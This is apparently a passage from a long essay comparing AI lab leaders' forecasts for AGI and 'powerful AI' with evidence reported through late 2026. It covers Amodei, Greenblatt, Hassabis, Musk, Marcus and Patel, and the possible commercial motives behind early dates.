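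| January 2026 | As little as one to two years, or considerably longer | 2027 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | One to three years, at about 50% | 2027–2029 |
| June 2026 | Likely if scaling continues for one or two more years | 2027–2028 |

Over twenty months, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year, from 2026 to 2027, so the predicted wait shortened by only about eight months.

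His confidence also seems to have fallen a little. In March 2025 he put the chance of powerful AI arriving by early 2029 at 70 to 80%, and eleven months later he put it at about 50%. According to a February 2025 statement that Fenwick quotes, powerful AI would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030", while a year later Amodei gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten years. These are offhand numbers, though, and he also told Patel he had "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years.

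### Greenblatt's case against early 2027

In November 2025 Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, but he thought systems at least that capable were more likely than not within ten years.

Redwood Research published Greenblatt's attempt to turn Amodei's description of powerful AI into tests. The AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote work of a typical research company in most scientific fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt would count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these by July 2027.

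Anthropic had published few intermediate forecasts, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. By June 2026, AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as productive. By September, it would have to succeed at most engineering tasks that take people many months, and by December it would have to automate research engineering almost completely.

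The existing trend was much slower. METR, which tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its trend implied that AI would succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Greenblatt also expected AI to do worse on the messy work inside a company than on METR's tests.

Greenblatt agreed that AI would eventually speed up its own development and beat the trend, but thought the big effect would come later. Engineers who worked ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress also depends on computing power and data. Even after AI had automated engineering, powerful AI might take another one to four years. He had more sympathy for the argument that AI could barely do independent software work eighteen months earlier, so any trend based on such a short history might be misleading.

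### The evidence in late 2026

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. ABC News contrasted the finding with Amodei's recent calls to slow down in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

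This is the feedback loop that Greenblatt had expected to matter later, so his 6% now looks somewhat low. But doubling the pace falls far short of automating research engineering by December. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a securities filing that month, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

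AI comes closest to meeting Amodei's description in mathematics, where a system that "can prove unsolved mathematical theorems" clearly exists. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

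The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real remote freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is a large gain in about a year, but the model still fails on more than half of the projects. The index also compares it with one paid professional, while Amodei's description requires more skill than the most capable humans have.

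The evidence on the other parts is mixed. In January 2026 Amodei cited a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By December, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they meet the requirement for tasks lasting hours and probably days, but not reliably for weeks. Running millions of copies is mostly a matter of computing power and is probably close, since more than a billion people already use AI. The evidence is weakest for novels and for scientific discoveries that, unlike proofs and code, nobody can check quickly. Amodei told Patel he was least sure about these tasks.

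Powerful AI as he described it therefore hasn't arrived, and with less than a month of 2026 left it almost certainly won't arrive this year. It could still come in 2027, and a "mild delay" of unstated length would allow for 2028.

By September 2026, Amodei was asking for a delay. He called exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his hope that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". This is the additional time he wants for safety work, not a forecast of when models will reach those levels.

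## Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk: the longer and the shorter forecast

Amodei had wished for more time well before September. In January 2026 he shared a stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos with Hassabis, who put AGI five to ten years away. Amodei thought one or two years might be enough, but told Hassabis, "I prefer your timelines." At the same meeting, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The remarks circulated widely, but no published credit links them to @tsarnick.

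### "The Day After AGI"

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired the conversation between Hassabis and Amodei. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript, she reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had forecast a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive abilities people have by the end of the decade. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later, while complaining that economists weren't preparing, he put it at "five to 10 years".

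The two statements don't quite fit together. Even odds by the end of 2030 would mean a 50% chance of AGI within five years, whereas "five to 10 years" only starts at about that point. He would sound a few years more cautious in a clip of the second statement than in a clip of the first.

Hassabis thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science because people can check the answers, while testing a prediction about a chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment, which takes time. He also said that solving an existing problem was much easier than coming up with the question or the theory, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might stand in the way. He suggested world models (systems that learn how their surroundings behave) and continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends) as candidates. He said continual learning "has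 not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*).

Hassabis also counts working robots as part of AGI. His definition is stricter than Amodei's "powerful AI", which needs no body, and stricter than the one in Google DeepMind's own safety paper, which covers only non-physical tasks. So some of the gap between the two men's dates comes from their different definitions.

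Most of the rest comes from a disagreement about AI that builds better AI. Amodei guessed models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's job, and would then speed up the development of their successors. He found it hard to see the whole process taking more than a few years. Hassabis could imagine this loop working in coding and mathematics, but thought closing it in messier fields might require AGI first. Amodei agreed that they differed over how fast the loop closes in coding.

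The evidence since then fits Hassabis's account fairly well. Most of the famous proofs that AI produced in late 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had already posed, in a field where people can check the answers. They provide little evidence about whether AI can invent the theory or the question. Amodei's forecast about software engineers has a deadline of January 2027, and models still seem to fall short of it, though they often finish a day's work on their own.

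The two were closer on jobs. Hassabis expected the next five years to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, with new jobs making up for lost ones, though he thought the first effects on internships and junior posts might show in 2026. Amodei stood by his warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years. After AGI, Hassabis said, "we would be in uncharted territory". He thought sharing the new wealth might be easier than finding what would give people's lives meaning once they no longer needed their jobs, and he suggested exploring the stars as one answer.

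Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported that Hassabis expected this to start in five years, and quoted the words "beginning in 2030". In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the same hope without a year, saying it would follow breakthroughs in fusion or solar power. That May, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that travel to the stars would happen in "the next 10, 20, 30 years" if people got the technology right. The 2030 date is at best the start of something he expects to take decades.

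### The foothills

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 with a line that Semafor quoted as "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He gave a longer version at Stanford later that week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published with a transcript. This version adds a guess that people looking back, perhaps ten years from now, will realize that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now".

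Hassabis used "singularity" to mean the era that AGI will bring. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) grouped his remark with Altman's claim to be in the singularity already, and defined the word as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis had more modestly described what was happening as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive.

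The Semafor interview could also mislead, because in it he says the singularity "means the era that we're in", whereas at Stanford he called it the era "that we will be in" when AGI arrives. The Stanford wording fits the metaphor better, since people in the foothills have yet to climb the mountain, and he added that there was "a lot more work" to do.

Hassabis predicted that AGI would arrive in 2030, give or take a year. The Stanford transcript prints this as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which is almost certainly a transcription error. He told Axios the same week that he still broadly expected 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. He predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, so that a century of change would take a decade.

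Hassabis chose the word "singularity" for effect. He told Semafor, of ending the show that way, "We debated it back and forth." He told Axios that his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. Although his language was strong, the date he gave was close to the one he had given in January.

By October, Hassabis had given up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal (InternetUA, 2026, *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ*) that AGI could be two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). That means late 2028 to late 2029, about a year earlier than he had said in May. In 2023 he had told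 another Wall Street Journal event that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023), a range that includes his new forecast.

Hassabis's definition of AGI was still demanding. Kanchwala reports that he wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This tests for the ability that he said at Davos was missing. The test would be hard to run because developers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data, and much less text survives from before 1911.

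### Musk's dates

Musk names years more readily than Hassabis. In April 2024, Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed him on X. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*, a Reuters story in the Otago Daily Times, quotes him defining AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and giving a slightly looser date, "probably next year, within two years". Morris notes that before the interview, Musk had not expected "full" AGI until 2029.

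He made a similar forecast at Davos on 22 January 2026, in a conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock. Reporters disagreed about how sure he was:

- Akram (2026), in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, published by the World Economic Forum, quotes him as saying "we might have" AI that beats any one person "by the end of this year".
- NDTV (2026) has the same "might", followed by "no later than next year".
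- Business Today (2026) has "Definitely by next year".
- NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that AI was "already" smarter than any individual human.

The second version is probably the closest to what he said, because its opening matches Akram's and it keeps the hesitations of speech. The last version presents a possibility as something that has already happened, and it contradicts the other report from the same news organisation.

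Musk's mid-2026 video is vaguer. Just after SpaceX, his rocket company, listed on the stock market, he said that AI and robots would produce so many goods that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". Quiroz-Gutierrez used the remark in the June 2026 Fortune article, under the headline claim that Altman's rivals expect AI to surpass people even sooner than 2030. The remark doesn't support that claim, because it gives no year and is about abundance, not intelligence.

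| When Musk said it | Prediction | Date named | Source | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2024 | "Full" AGI | 2029 | Morris | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025, or within two years | Morris; Otago Daily Times | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans | Within five years, so by spring 2029 | Morris | Open, but he has since given a later date |
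| January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | Perhaps end of 2026, 2027 at the latest | NDTV | Not so far |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all humans together | 2030 or 2031 | NDTV | Open |
| January and summer 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | Already | Axios | No agreed test |
| June 2026 | Money stops being relevant | None | Quiroz-Gutierrez | Nothing to check |

The 2025 forecast was clearly wrong as a claim about general ability, since even the much better models of late 2026 fail on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. "Smarter" is a loose word, though, and AI had beaten the best people at particular tasks long before 2025. AI smarter than any human looks very unlikely to arrive in the last few weeks of 2026, but Musk said only that it "might", so strictly speaking his forecast for that year can't be wrong.

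Hassabis's date has been getting closer, while Musk's dates have mostly stayed the same distance away. Musk's date for a machine that beats any one person moved from the end of 2025 to between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, a delay of one to two years. His date for AI that beats everyone together moved by roughly the same amount. The two interviews were about twenty-one months apart, so the second milestone was five years away in both 2024 and 2026.

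Musk does not say in any of these quotations that his own company, xAI, will get there first. Both times, he added a caveat that the headlines left out, which is that AI needs more electricity than is available. At Davos he warned that the industry would soon make more chips than it could switch on. He also told that audience that, for quality of life, it was "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right, though this is a poor rule for forecasting.

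### Who gains from an early date

Morris observed that Musk tends to predict dates that are too early, particularly when he has a product to sell. Musk had promised self-driving Teslas for years, and a SpaceX flight to Mars by 2024. At the time of the Tangen interview, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI.

Some researchers suspect the whole industry of the same thing. Barfield (March 2025) pointed out in *Startups and academics clash* that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told him that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". Kersting thought warnings about AI's dangers served the same purpose, since a company that says its technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate is also telling everyone else to depend on it.

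Barfield also cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that larger language models alone would not reach human level. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question was about method, so the result is weaker evidence against early dates than it looks. Hassabis also thinks something may be missing, but he still expects AGI by about 2029.

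Hassabis shares some of the suspicion. At Stanford he said, without naming anyone, that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and that the public might be picking up on ulterior motives such as raising money.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, was blunter in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote in the summer of 2026 that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. He complained that none of the people announcing the singularity had defined it, so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology hasn't escaped human control, because people can still shut it off, and that people haven't merged with machines. He also tried the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, using ten tasks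 from his bet with Miles Brundage about what AI would be able to do. By his count, AI could manage no more than two.

Marcus listed AGI by 2025 among Musk's failed predictions and called Hassabis's "foothills" safer. Marcus's complaint about definitions is fair to Musk, whose posts contain nothing a reader can test, but less fair to Hassabis, who had explained at Stanford what he meant. The count of two also predates the autumn's mathematical results, and Marcus did the scoring himself. He does not expect a singularity this decade.

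The lab heads may well believe their forecasts, and a commercial motive doesn't make a forecast false. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies using them. If so, the forecasts are sincere but come from an unusually optimistic group.

The lab heads also disagree with one another, which counts against the idea that they all choose the date that sells best. The Davos forecasts give sceptics some support, however. Minton Beddoes noted that Anthropic was raising a new round of money and, unlike Google DeepMind, was independent, and Hassabis, who has Google's backing, gave the longest estimate. But three or four people are too few to establish a pattern, and Hassabis shortened his estimate in October while Google was still backing him.

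Dwarkesh Patel is a better test, because he has no lab to fund. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. A podcaster who covers AI benefits from excitement about the subject, but Patel had the same podcast when he held the longer estimate, so that can't easily explain why he changed his mind.

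Other people have seen the same results and changed their forecasts less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which isn't directly comparable with Patel's 2030 because full automation is a higher bar than matching experts. But Erdil thinks it much more likely than not that 2029 will begin without the kind of AI that Musk had predicted for the end of 2025.
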